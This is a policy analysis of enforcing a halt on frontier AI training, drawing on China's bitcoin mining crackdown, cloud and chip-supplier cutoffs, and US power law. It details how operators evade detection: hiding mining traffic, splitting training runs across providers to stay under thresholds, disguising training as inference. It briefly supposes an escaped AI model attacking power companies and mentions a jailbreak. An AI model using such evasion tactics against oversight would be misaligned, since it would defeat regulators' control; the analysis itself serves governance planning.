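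On May 21, 2021, a State Council committee chaired by Vice Premier Liu He said the country would crack down on bitcoin mining and trading. Inner Mongolia had already proposed in February to close its mines, and other provinces followed. Sichuan, where miners used hydropower and hoped to be safe, waited until June 18 to order 26 projects to close by June 20. Caixin's *The Fall of China's Last Bitcoin Mining Haven* (2021) describes one that had held 80,000 machines at its peak and shut down at 9 p.m. on June 19. By June 21, bitcoin's global hash rate had fallen 48 percent from its mid-May peak.

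The provincial order would thus have met a 72-hour deadline, but the central one did not. Most of the delay came before Sichuan acted.

Researchers at Cambridge University estimated China's share of world bitcoin mining from data supplied by mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and split the rewards. The earlier figures come from Rauchs (2021), *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*, and the later ones from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The most recent estimate, from Philpot (2026), *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, isn't strictly comparable because a mining-services firm produced it using a different method.

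| Period | China's estimated share of world mining | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Rauchs |
| April 2021 | 46% | Rauchs |
| July and August 2021 | About 0% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | Philpot |

China's share had been falling for well over a year before the ban, so the ban doesn't explain the whole decline. The figure of zero is also probably wrong. The Cambridge researchers doubted that miners could have built so much hidden capacity in a single month. They thought it more likely that many had never stopped, and had spent the summer routing their traffic through foreign servers to hide their location. By September these miners apparently felt safe enough to use Chinese servers again.

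For a while, people abroad believed that Bitcoin mining in China had fallen to zero. In October 2021, *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner* (Mathis, 2021) reported that the crackdown had "effectively eliminated" mining in China. In December, several people in the industry told CNBC that as much as 20 percent of the world's miners were still there, and Cambridge's next figures supported them.

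China's mining can grow even as its share of the world total falls. Philpot's 12.2 percent amounts to about 115 EH/s, close to the 121 EH/s or so that Cambridge's figures give for the entire world in August 2021. Machines have become much more efficient since then, so China's mines use far less electricity than the world's did, but they still do a great deal of banned computing.

### How miners hid

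CNBC interviewed a cryptocurrency miner in Sichuan it called Ben. He ran 1,000 machines on grid electricity and scattered them around the country wherever friends had spare industrial power. Another 5,000 drew electricity directly from small local sources such as dams, which don't show up on the main grid. At one site he had paid a one-time fee to lease a whole power plant. A mining pool helped him set up a server that made thousands of machines look like five to anyone watching the network.

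The authorities noticed Ben anyway. He said the state-owned phone company, China Telecom, reports suspicious activity to the central government, which tells the province or town, which calls the power plant. The plant's owner liked Ben and covered for him. Ben switched off for a few days, disguised his traffic better and started again.

How miners fared depended heavily on their size. The largest operators left the country. The owner of the Sichuan site in Caixin's story sent teams to look for locations in North America and Kazakhstan, and his company bought a Canadian oilfield before the site closed. Small miners survived, but an expert told CNBC that medium-sized ones were "100% screwed" because they couldn't sell their machines at a decent price and used too much electricity to hide.

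Much of the computing moved abroad. Kazakhstan's share of world mining rose from 8.2 percent in April 2021 to 18.1 percent in August, and the world's hash rate had almost fully recovered by the end of the year. Chinese AI labs might also try to continue their training runs abroad, although Beijing now controls researchers' passports and the export of AI technology much more tightly than it controlled miners.

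### Why orders weaken on the way down

Beijing's orders depend on provincial and city officials, who often have something to lose by carrying them out. In 2019 Sichuan set up zones for industries that could use hydropower it would otherwise have wasted. The cryptocurrency mine owner in Caixin's story became a regular guest at government events, where people credited him with helping to lift locals out of poverty. The South China Morning Post reported that local authorities elsewhere had also welcomed mines for the investment, and that most mines called themselves technology or big data companies.

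The same temptation exists in Xinjiang today. A private miner who started there in late 2024 told Reuters, in a story carried by LexisNexis, that much of the region's energy can't be sent elsewhere. If nobody uses it for mining, the electricity is wasted and local power companies earn nothing from it.

Officials also tell their superiors what they want to hear. In 2017 Xiao Yi, the party chief of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, helped arrange a $1.69 billion deal for what TechNode (2021) calls a "supercomputer computing service center," which turned out to be a large cryptocurrency mine. The company behind it ran more than 160,000 machines at one point. Prosecutors said Xiao hid the mine by having city departments fake statistical reports and reclassify its electricity use, according to VOI's *Chinese Government Official Sentenced To Life In Prison For Illegal Operations*. Coinlive, a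 cryptocurrency news site, reports that he told companies to "put up a performance" when other officials came to inspect.

A court sentenced Xiao to life in prison in August 2023. Caixin (2023) reported that it also convicted him of taking more than 125 million yuan in bribes, so the sentence doesn't show how severely an official would be punished for hiding a mine alone. Most of the deception also happened before the national ban. Still, a city government concealed one of the more conspicuous kinds of building in China for several years, and nothing suggests that AI data centers would be harder to disguise on paper.

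Even state bodies mined cryptocurrency. In December 2021 the party's anti-corruption agency said it had found dozens of state-owned entities in Zhejiang province mining with public resources. Of the nearly 50 people it punished, 21 worked for state-owned companies or party agencies. In neighboring Jiangsu, a regulator traced 21 percent of the internet addresses involved in mining to state-owned institutions.

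Beijing tried to change these incentives. In September 2021, four months after Liu's committee announced the crackdown, the planning agency NDRC and ten other agencies issued detailed rules. The rules banned new mines, forbade power companies to supply miners, and made blocking new mines part of how Beijing judges local governments' energy saving, according to a summary on gov.cn, the government's website. The last measure could lead officials either to search for mines or to avoid finding them, because any msites they found could hurt their careers.

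In June 2022, Shanghai's economy and information technology commission told data center operators to check their own sites for cryptocurrency mining and sign a pledge not to take part. Operators who broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record.

Rivalry between agencies also weakens enforcement, though there is less evidence that it harmed the mining ban. The Carnegie Endowment says that an agency's place in the list of signatories to a major rule affects its budget and its officials' careers. In AI, the CAC cares most about controlling information, while the NDRC has to protect growth and has promoted reviews of the economic effects of new rules. Both would have to enforce a training halt. An order from Xi Jinping would silence open disagreement but might not produce careful inspections.

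Companies also learn to wait out crackdowns, because Chinese regulators often enforce rules in campaigns, with a burst of inspections followed by a quieter period. Beijing had cracked down on cryptocurrencies several times before 2021 and later relented. Some miners therefore assumed the new ban was bravado ahead of the party's centenary that July, shut down for a few weeks and then resumed mining.

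The campaign against mining continues nearly five years after the ban. In February 2026, eight government departments issued another notice on virtual currencies. CryptoSlate (2026) reports that it directs the NDRC and the provinces to keep shutting down existing mines.

### Would AI labs be easier to stop?

A good counterargument is that officials had to find thousands of mines, many of them run by people they had never heard of, but could summon the heads of all the main AI labs to one room. The labs are more like Ant and Didi than like Ben, because they have famous founders, public products and investors who expect a share listing.

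The technology also favors the government. Mining machines work independently and exchange very little data, so a miner can put ten in a village and ten in a factory with almost no loss. A large training run needs thousands of advanced chips that constantly share results over fast connections, so a lab can't easily scatter them. A lab that tried to hide would be in at least as bad a position as the medium-sized miners.

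But electricity use alone might not expose the smallest runs. Ben's two Sichuan sites used 12 and 8 megawatts. Their 20-megawatt total matches the threshold in the American data center moratorium bill and is close to what the smallest practical frontier run needs. The leading labs' runs are likely to be larger and on tighter schedules, but an ambitious lab could exceed the test order's threshold with no more electricity than one underground miner used.

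A secret training run would also be easier to disguise than a mining operation. Miners had to pretend to be cloud companies, whereas an AI lab already is one or rents from one. Finding thousands of busy chips in a lab's data center wouldn't prove a violation, because the test order lets the lab keep serving customers. An inspector would have to tell training from inference, which is much harder than telling a mining machine from a server.

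Beijing's own wishes may matter even more. Officials classified mining as an industry "to be eliminated" and gave up little by closing it, but they are counting on AI for growth and military strength. Local officials protected miners against the central government's wishes, and they would find it much easier to protect a lab that the central government had told them to support a month earlier.

On this record, Beijing could probably stop the known training runs in time and hold the labs to the order for six months if it wanted to, since it kept Didi's app out of the stores for three times as long. It would have more trouble finding a run that a lab had moved to an obscure site with the help of a friendly city government. Central inspectors would improve its chances. In the years after 2013, officials in several smoggy provinces under-reported pollution and disabled air monitors to protect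 local factories, and this changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. But those teams took years to set up, and Beijing would need them in the first week of a halt.

### What outsiders could see

Foreigners could easily confirm that Ant hadn't listed and that Didi's app was missing. Bitcoin mining was harder to follow. Anyone can estimate the world's total hash rate from the public record of transactions, so a large shutdown shows up within days, but the record doesn't show where the machines are.

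In December 2025, officials inspected Bitcoin mines in Xinjiang and the global hash rate fell sharply. Harper's *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (2025) reported industry sources' estimate that about 100 EH/s had gone offline. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) then compared data from individual mining pools and found that the steepest drops were in pools serving North America, where a cold snap had led miners to cut their power use. A lasting loss of about 20 EH/s might plausibly have come from China. Some Xinjiang miners may also have switched off for the weekend to avoid the inspectors and returned afterward, which would have left hardly any trace.

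An outsider watching an AI halt would have much less evidence, because no public figure shows when a lab starts or stops training. The labs' chatbots would keep answering questions, as the test order allows. Foreign governments might hear about the summonses, and they would notice if the labs stopped releasing better models, but labs often go months between releases anyway. In the first weeks, a sincere Chinese halt and a fake one could look almost the same to US officials.

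## Enforcing a halt through cloud providers and chip suppliers

Labs often train on computers that another company owns, so if a lab defied a halt, the government could give its order to that company instead. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All but Meta rent computers to others. A cloud provider has a contract with each large customer, so it knows who the customer is and how many chips it rents. It can also disconnect a lab remotely, without the lab's cooperation.

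### How many chips a run needs

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 100,000 of them running at 40 percent of capacity perform about 4 × 10^19 operations a second. At that speed, 10^26 operations take about 29 days. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, the cluster draws about 140 megawatts.

Google's newer TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so 100,000 of them would finish the 29-day run in less than 13 days. Newer hardware also needs less power for the same work. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which works out to about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing. At that rate, the 29-day run would need about 110 megawatts.

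A big lab could easily fit such a run among its other work. The equivalent of 100,000 H100s is less than 6 percent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and all of OpenAI's chips could complete 10^26 operations in about 40 hours. Finishing a run within the test order's 72 hours takes about 965,000 H100s, and by Epoch AI's median estimates four labs had at least that many. In theory, any of them could stop its other work, start a run when the order arrived and finish it before the deadline. Few labs could rearrange their work that quickly, but the possibility is a reason to make an order to suppliers take effect immediately.

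### Who owns the labs' computers

| Lab | Main owners of its computers | What a cutoff of cloud customers would stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Nearly everything |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google | Nearly everything |
| Google DeepMind | Google | Very little |
| Meta | Meta, with some rented from Google and CoreWeave | The rented part |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | Very little |

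Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI accounted for about 52 percent of the five labs' computing at the end of 2025. An order requiring cloud providers to cut off their customers would miss most of that computing. The government would have to order Google, Meta and SpaceX to stop their own training, so it would again be relying on the developers.

OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to reach, but their list of suppliers is growing. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that TensorWave, a smaller cloud company, will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD chips under a six-year deal. That is enough power for three of the 140-megawatt clusters. OpenAI has also leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's SB Energy, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). A landlord may control the building and its power supply but not the machines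 inside.

Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). It is also setting up essentially its own data centers through a program called Anthropic Direct, but outside partners will find the buildings and power, manage the sites, and lease the computing to Anthropic. The company spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while its signed leases for future capacity came to about $321.4 billion at the end of June, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The government could therefore still give the order to a company other than Anthropic, though it might be one that officials had never dealt with.

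The five labs use less than a third of the world's AI chips. Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which implies a total of about 20 million. A developer can complete a run above the threshold in six months with about 16,000 H100s, so a little-known one could rent enough chips without officials having any reason to watch it.

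### Cutting off access

Disconnecting the lab is the supplier measure that best fits a 72-hour deadline. A provider can cancel the lab's passwords, close its network connections or turn off the machines. All the providers would have to act at about the same time, because labs save copies of a half-trained model throughout a run and can resume from the latest one elsewhere. Forlini reports that Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at different providers. The software would help Anthropic use any capacity left at a provider that hadn't yet received the order, though that doesn't mean it can move a run from one kind of chip to another halfway through.

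Providers couldn't halt a lab quickly by using their ordinary right to end a contract. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that either side can end SpaceX's two agreements with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, but that neither can give notice before January 2027. A provider that disconnected a lab sooner would need legal protection, such as the protection the Defense Production Act gives companies that obey orders under it.

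Cutting off everything would also take ChatGPT and Claude offline, which the test order doesn't require. A narrower cutoff might spare some customers, because the big clouds also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a lab may have no operational control over this capacity and so be unable to switch it to research. The government could leave that capacity running and close only the clusters that the labs control. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon would keep it, but people who use the labs' own apps would lose them unless the provider could separate the machines serving those apps from the ones used for training.

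### Identity checks and reports of large runs

Rules that make cloud companies verify their customers' identities add little in the case of OpenAI, since Microsoft already knows its customer. They would be more useful for finding an unknown developer, but the American rules focus on foreigners. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that hackers could misuse. The rule was still a proposal when President Biden left office.

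Commerce has since attached identity checks to chip exports. Its January 2026 conditions for selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China cover how the buyer screens its customers and keeps out unauthorized remote users, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, requires overseas data centers and chip exporters to check whether anyone in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo owns or controls their customers. Neither rule requires an American cloud company to tell the government when an American customer rents 20,000 chips.

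A developer can get around identity checks by renting through a shell company or a reseller. Reselling is already common. Microsoft, for example, rents some computing capacity from smaller cloud providers and rents it out to its own customers, so the company that owns a chip may not know who is using it.

The United States has tried reporting rules too. Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report training runs. It also required companies to report the location and size of any cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s at full speed. The order counted only machines in a single data center, so two sites with 60,000 H100s each would not have had to be reported. A new version would need a much lower threshold to cover the 16,000-chip clusters that could break the test order, and it would have to be in force well before a halt began.

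### Withholding chips, parts and updates

Chipmakers can stop shipments quickly. By November 26, a week after the new export rule took effect, Nvidia had halted server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a headline carried with The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). But chips already installed keep running, and a lab's computing power might keep growing for a while after sales stopped, because data centers can take weeks or months to put delivered chips into operation. An order to Nvidia alone would also leave labs free to get chips from AMD, Google and Amazon.

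A ban on spare parts would affect training runs already under way, but slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and problems in the chips were the largest single cause. Many such faults need only a restart. When a part has to be replaced, a lab could use the spares that data centers keep or take parts from machines it needed less. It could probably finish a 29-day run before the shortage became serious.

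Withholding **software updates** would do even less within six months. The software already on the machines would keep working, and engineers often avoid changing it during a training run. A supplier could instead send an update that disabled the chips, but the lab could refuse to install it.

**Location checks** are closer to practical use. A server in a known place sends a chip a coded request and times the response. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick response proves that the chip is nearby. An owner can delay the response, but that only makes the chip look farther away. The Chip Security Act, introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to have some way of verifying their location, and Nvidia has developed optional software that can do this. Location checks would help catch smugglers, but they would help much less with a domestic halt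 because they don't show what a chip is computing.

Researchers have also proposed locks that would slow or stop a chip unless it regularly received a new permit. In principle, these could enforce a halt even against a lab that owned its computers. Nvidia opposes them, arguing that hackers could exploit any built-in kill switch, a serious objection when the same chips serve hospitals and banks. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips had such features, which Nvidia denied.

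Locks would also take years to cover enough of the world's chips, so a government that wanted to use them in an emergency would have to require them years ahead. If every chip sold from now on had a lock, and the world's computing power doubled every nine months, as the power of newly sold chips does, three quarters of all computing power would be on locked chips after 18 months. But the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 would still have no locks, and they would be enough for more than a thousand clusters of 16,000.

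### Telling training from inference

A cloud provider can measure how much power a customer's machines draw and how much data moves between them, even though it usually can't read the customer's code or data. In pre-training, thousands of chips exchange results every few seconds and run at a high, steady load. Serving users takes much smaller groups of chips, and the load rises and falls with the time of day. A provider should therefore be able to recognize a pre-training run on 100,000 chips fairly easily. Anthropic warns investors that its cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs, according to Forlini.

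Reinforcement learning is harder to recognize, because running a model on practice tasks looks much like serving customers. A lab could also claim that a steady load came from a business customer processing millions of documents overnight. To check this, an inspector would need the lab's records of which jobs ran on which chips, and a way to confirm that the records were genuine. Outside measurements could help the inspector decide where to look, but might not prove a violation.

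A lab can also split a run across sites. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model in several data centers in 2023, using its own fast network. With slower links, each site can train a copy of the model separately for a while before the sites combine their results, though this is less efficient. If five providers each hosted 20,000 H100s for a lab, each would see only about 2 × 10^25 operations in 29 days, a fifth of the threshold, and would not know that the lab had broken the order.

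Someone would have to add up each lab's computing use across all its providers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November export rule does this for "linked data centers," sites networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. The law firm suggests that companies with several sites consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Some will do so simply to comply, but the separation could also make a divided training run harder to spot. For a domestic halt, the government would need records from every provider, matched by customer, and no American agency is known to collect them.

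### Falling costs and a fixed threshold

Detection will get harder as AI gets cheaper. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of running a model, which can fall faster than the cost of training one. But some of the same improvements, such as training methods that make small models more capable, also reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability.

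If training needs fell by the full 13-fold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 8 × 10^24 a year from now. A lab could train it in six months on about 1,200 H100s instead of 16,000, and many more companies could rent it that many chips. During the six months of the test order, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 3.6. By the end of the order, a lab that stayed just under the threshold could build a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10^26 operations at the start.

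The real rate for training is probably lower. Whatever the rate, a fixed threshold will still cover the largest runs but miss more and more models that match those that first worried officials. The government could lower the threshold every few months, but it would then have to monitor many more customers, including universities and ordinary businesses.

### Suppliers with money in the labs

The companies that would enforce a halt stand to lose a lot from it. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are all investors in Anthropic, as well as its competitors and customers. Nvidia has a $30 billion stake in OpenAI, down from a planned $100 billion, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). A supplier in this position might interpret an order as narrowly as possible or avoid looking closely at a suspicious workload.

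The contracts may also give cloud providers a financial reason to resist cutting off a lab. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it never uses the computers. But it pays only as the providers make the capacity available. If the government told Anthropic to stop training, the providers could keep the computers available and would probably still get paid, but they might not if the government told them to withhold the computers. SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic will be worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, so a complete cutoff could cost SpaceX up to $19 billion over six months. A government that wanted suppliers to cooperate willingly might have to compensate them.

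Rivalry could also distort enforcement. Google would be cutting off Anthropic's training while deciding how strictly to interpret the order for its own lab, Google DeepMind. It would have a strong incentive to enforce the halt promptly against its competitor and less incentive to scrutinize itself, so outside inspectors would be most needed at companies that both own the computers and train the models.

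Suppliers sometimes report problems despite these interests. Amazon reportedly took the Fable 5 jailbreak to the Treasury secretary even though it has a stake in Anthropic. But reporting one flaw cost Amazon far less than a six-month halt would. Fining suppliers heavily for hiding a run and protecting them from lawsuits for reporting one would make them more reliable than appealing to their sense of duty would.

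### Chinese clouds and Chinese labs abroad

In China, too, some suppliers are also developers. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent all rent out computing and develop models. But Beijing can summon them all at once, and it knows a good deal about where the computers are because it steers where companies build data centers. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe how Beijing discouraged its labs from buying Nvidia's H200 after Washington allowed limited sales. The H200 was better than the Chinese chips available, but Beijing wanted the labs to buy Chinese ones. Beijing can thus influence what its labs buy as well as what Huawei sells, but neither power would stop the labs from using chips they already have.

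Chinese labs also rent computers in other countries, which let them use Nvidia chips that they couldn't import. The November rule keeps but narrows Commerce's old position that renting out computing is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule regulates the chips instead of the rental. A company needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide large amounts of computing to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The requirement also applies if the data center takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived.

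The News International puts the threshold for "large amounts" at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. At 40 percent of full speed, those chips would need more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations. The rule is therefore much stricter about size than the test order, and would cover even a run that a lab had divided among twenty data centers. It is also much slower, because data centers that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license before they "face future export restrictions." That threat is effective only against owners who expect to need more American chips.

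The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media, so a company that runs one abroad might try to use some of the same chips for training. It also doesn't cover Huawei chips that contain no American technology, though Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) found no evidence of significant Huawei sales outside China. To discourage evasion, Commerce now requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except chips for American companies. It has also warned that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions.

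Chinese labs already have less computing power to rent. Moonshot recently canceled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, The News International reported. The new rule could also delay Z.ai's next flagship model into 2027, although the company was already behind schedule because American labs had made it harder to train on their models' answers.

If the United States and China agreed to a halt, Washington could help stop runs that Beijing can't easily reach. Beijing could tell Moonshot's executives to end a run in Indonesia, but it couldn't send inspectors to check or order the data center's owner to disconnect the company. Washington could threaten to cut off the owner's supply of chips, and the new identity checks may give American officials a better record of what Chinese labs rent abroad than Beijing has. The two governments would have to share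 that information, and neither has much practice doing so.

The rule may make such help less necessary over time, because Chinese labs that can no longer rent Nvidia chips abroad will train more at home, increasingly on Huawei chips. Beijing could stop those training runs more easily, but Washington would find it harder to confirm that they had stopped.

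## Cutting electricity to data centers

If a lab and its cloud provider both ignored a halt, a government could try to cut off the data center's electricity. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips needs about 140 megawatts and stops immediately without power. But no American law lets officials disconnect a customer because of what its computers are doing, and many new data centers generate some of their own electricity.

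### Who controls the switch

The Federal Power Act of 1935 divides authority over electricity between the federal government and the states. The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* explains that states choose the types and locations of power plants. States also regulate local utilities and retail sales, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees wholesale sales and transmission between states. Regional grid operators match supply to demand, and the Energy Department has emergency powers.

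A data center on the grid is usually a retail customer, so the company that would disconnect it is a local utility regulated by the state. Utilities can cut off customers who don't pay or who endanger the grid, but they generally have a duty to serve everyone else. The president can't order state regulators to change this, because the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that the federal government may not make state officials carry out a federal program. He would need a federal law that binds the utility or the data center directly.

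### Backup generators in the summer of 2026

The best-known emergency power is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. It lets the energy secretary order temporary connections between facilities, and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity. The secretary can use it in wartime, or when a shortage, a sudden rise in demand or "other causes" create an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2025) counts 16 events since 2000 in which the Department of Energy used the power, 11 of them involving weather. One set of orders lasted four hours on each of two days, and another lasted almost 21 months.

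During a winter storm in January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright began using section 202(c) to let grid operators move data centers onto their own backup generators. On May 18, in unusually hot weather, he gave this authority to PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic. Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026) explains that the order lasted three days and that PJM could use it only as a last resort, when rolling blackouts were close or had begun.

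Wright issued six such authorizations between May and midsummer to PJM and to Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid from Montana to Louisiana. Neither operator had used them by then, according to Hoplamazian's *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders*. PJM came closest in early July, when demand set a record and PJM warned large customers to be ready to switch within 15 minutes. Wright gave PJM similar authority for two days in September, and *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports another order in October.

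These orders are the closest precedent for a federal power cutoff, but they would not have stopped a training run. A data center that switches to its backup generators keeps computing, and the orders were meant to keep everyone's power on, including the data center's. They also fit the wording of section 202(c), because running a backup generator is "generation," but an order to leave the generators off as well would not require anyone to generate or deliver electricity.

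The July warning does show that a grid operator can reach its largest customers within minutes. But an attempt to halt labs by cutting their power would probably fail for legal reasons long before the 72-hour deadline became an obstacle.

### The Campbell coal plant

The main court fight over section 202(c) concerns a May 2025 order from the Energy Department. It required Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, to keep running its J.H. Campbell coal plant, which was due to close the following week. Michigan and several environmental groups challenged the order.

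On September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled against the Department of Energy in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that section 202(c) applies when inadequate electricity supply risks substantial harm and the department, rather than the states, needs to act immediately. The government's lawyer had argued that the secretary had "sole discretion" to decide how much risk of a shortage was too much. The court thought such a broad reading would invite "frequent federal interventions" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

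An order to cut off a lab would almost certainly fail that test, because a dangerous AI model is not an electricity shortage. Government lawyers could argue that the ruling does not apply, since it protects state control of power plants and a data center is a customer. But the Act also leaves retail service to the states. In wartime the secretary could act without finding a shortage, but could still order only the kinds of action the section lists.

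*The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026), an essay written before the ruling, adds an objection based on the major questions doctrine. It points out that before Campbell, the department had used section 202(c) only when a utility, a state or a grid operator requested it. It also quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett's view that an agency regulating "outside its wheelhouse" has probably exceeded its authority. Stopping AI research would be much further from the department's usual work than keeping an old coal plant open, which is at least about electricity.

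The US government has restricted energy use before. During the First World War, the federal Fuel Administration banned heating in certain buildings on "Heatless Mondays." But Congress had passed a law in 1917 giving President Wilson sweeping control of fuel, and the aim was to relieve a coal shortage.

After losing in court, the Energy Department issued a seventh order for Campbell in November, by which time the plant had cost its owner more than $300 million (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). The court refused a rehearing in December (Michigan Department of Attorney General, 2026, *Federal Court Denies DOE Rehearing on Campbell Coal Plant Order*). Judges took almost 16 months to void the first order, and the department kept renewing it in the meantime. A determined administration might keep a lab disconnected for six months in the same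 way. But Consumers Energy obeyed and sought to recover its costs from electricity customers, whereas a lab that lost power would ask a judge for an emergency order the same day.

### An attack on the grid itself

Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015, lets the energy secretary order whatever measures he thinks necessary to protect or restore critical parts of the grid once the president has declared a grid security emergency in writing. The emergency can be an actual or imminent cyberattack, electromagnetic pulse, solar storm or physical attack. The orders can bind users of critical grid infrastructure as well as its owners, and those users might include a data center drawing hundreds of megawatts.

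This provision is a better legal basis than section 202(c) if an escaped model is breaking into power companies. The secretary could plausibly order utilities to disconnect the data center running the model. The lab might argue that the provision requires a "malicious act" and that a malfunctioning model has no malice, but few judges would want to restore power on that ground during an attack.

Section 215A would not support a general halt, because most training runs do not threaten the grid. Its orders also expire after 15 days unless the president declares that the emergency continues. Keeping data centers disconnected for six months would take 13 consecutive orders.

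### Texas's disconnection law

Texas law provides for disconnecting data centers, but only during electricity shortages. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) says that the state adopted requirements in 2025 for data centers to join programs that reduce demand and to accept being disconnected first. The law, Senate Bill 6, covers customers of at least 75 megawatts. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off when the grid operator is already disconnecting customers to prevent a wider blackout.

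Texas could not lawfully use that equipment to stop a training run when electricity was plentiful. But the equipment would already be in place if Congress or the state legislature later allowed officials to use it for a halt. It would work on the 140-megawatt cluster, but not on many older sites or on a 16,000-chip cluster, which draws only about 22 megawatts and could still be used to break the test order.

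PJM has proposed something similar. New data centers of 50 megawatts or more would lose power first in a shortage unless they brought their own generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that in October federal regulators rejected a plan to put more of the burden of shortages on data centers. Rules like PJM's would protect households, but they would also encourage labs to build power plants that a utility can't switch off.

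### Turbines, diesel and batteries

Some data centers already have their own gas plants. The Congressional Research Service lists 360 megawatts of gas turbines at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, enough for two 140-megawatt clusters. It also lists plans for 4.5 gigawatts at Homer City, Pennsylvania. To stop sites like these, the government would also have to shut off the gas, which means dealing with a pipeline company under different laws.

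Backup generators are a smaller obstacle. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Due to Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) estimates that the country has more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation. That is about five times the power that the five leading labs' chips used at the end of 2025, although much of it is presumably at sites other than data centers. A lab would also struggle to keep its generators fueled. A diesel generator burns roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, so a 140-megawatt cluster would need about 235,000 gallons a day, delivered by 26 tanker trucks that the government could easily see and turn back.

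Backup batteries usually last only long enough for the generators to start, and some AI sites have neither. Microsoft said in 2025 that the AI chips at its new Atlanta site had no backup generators or batteries because the local grid was reliable enough. A utility could stop that site immediately by cutting its power.

In April 2026, the civil rights group NAACP sued xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, over more than two dozen gas turbines in Mississippi that power one of its data centers. The turbines can produce at least 495 megawatts. The NAACP says they need permits under the Clean Air Act and wants a court to shut them down until xAI gets the permits. State regulators had decided that the turbines didn't need permits because they were mobile and temporary.

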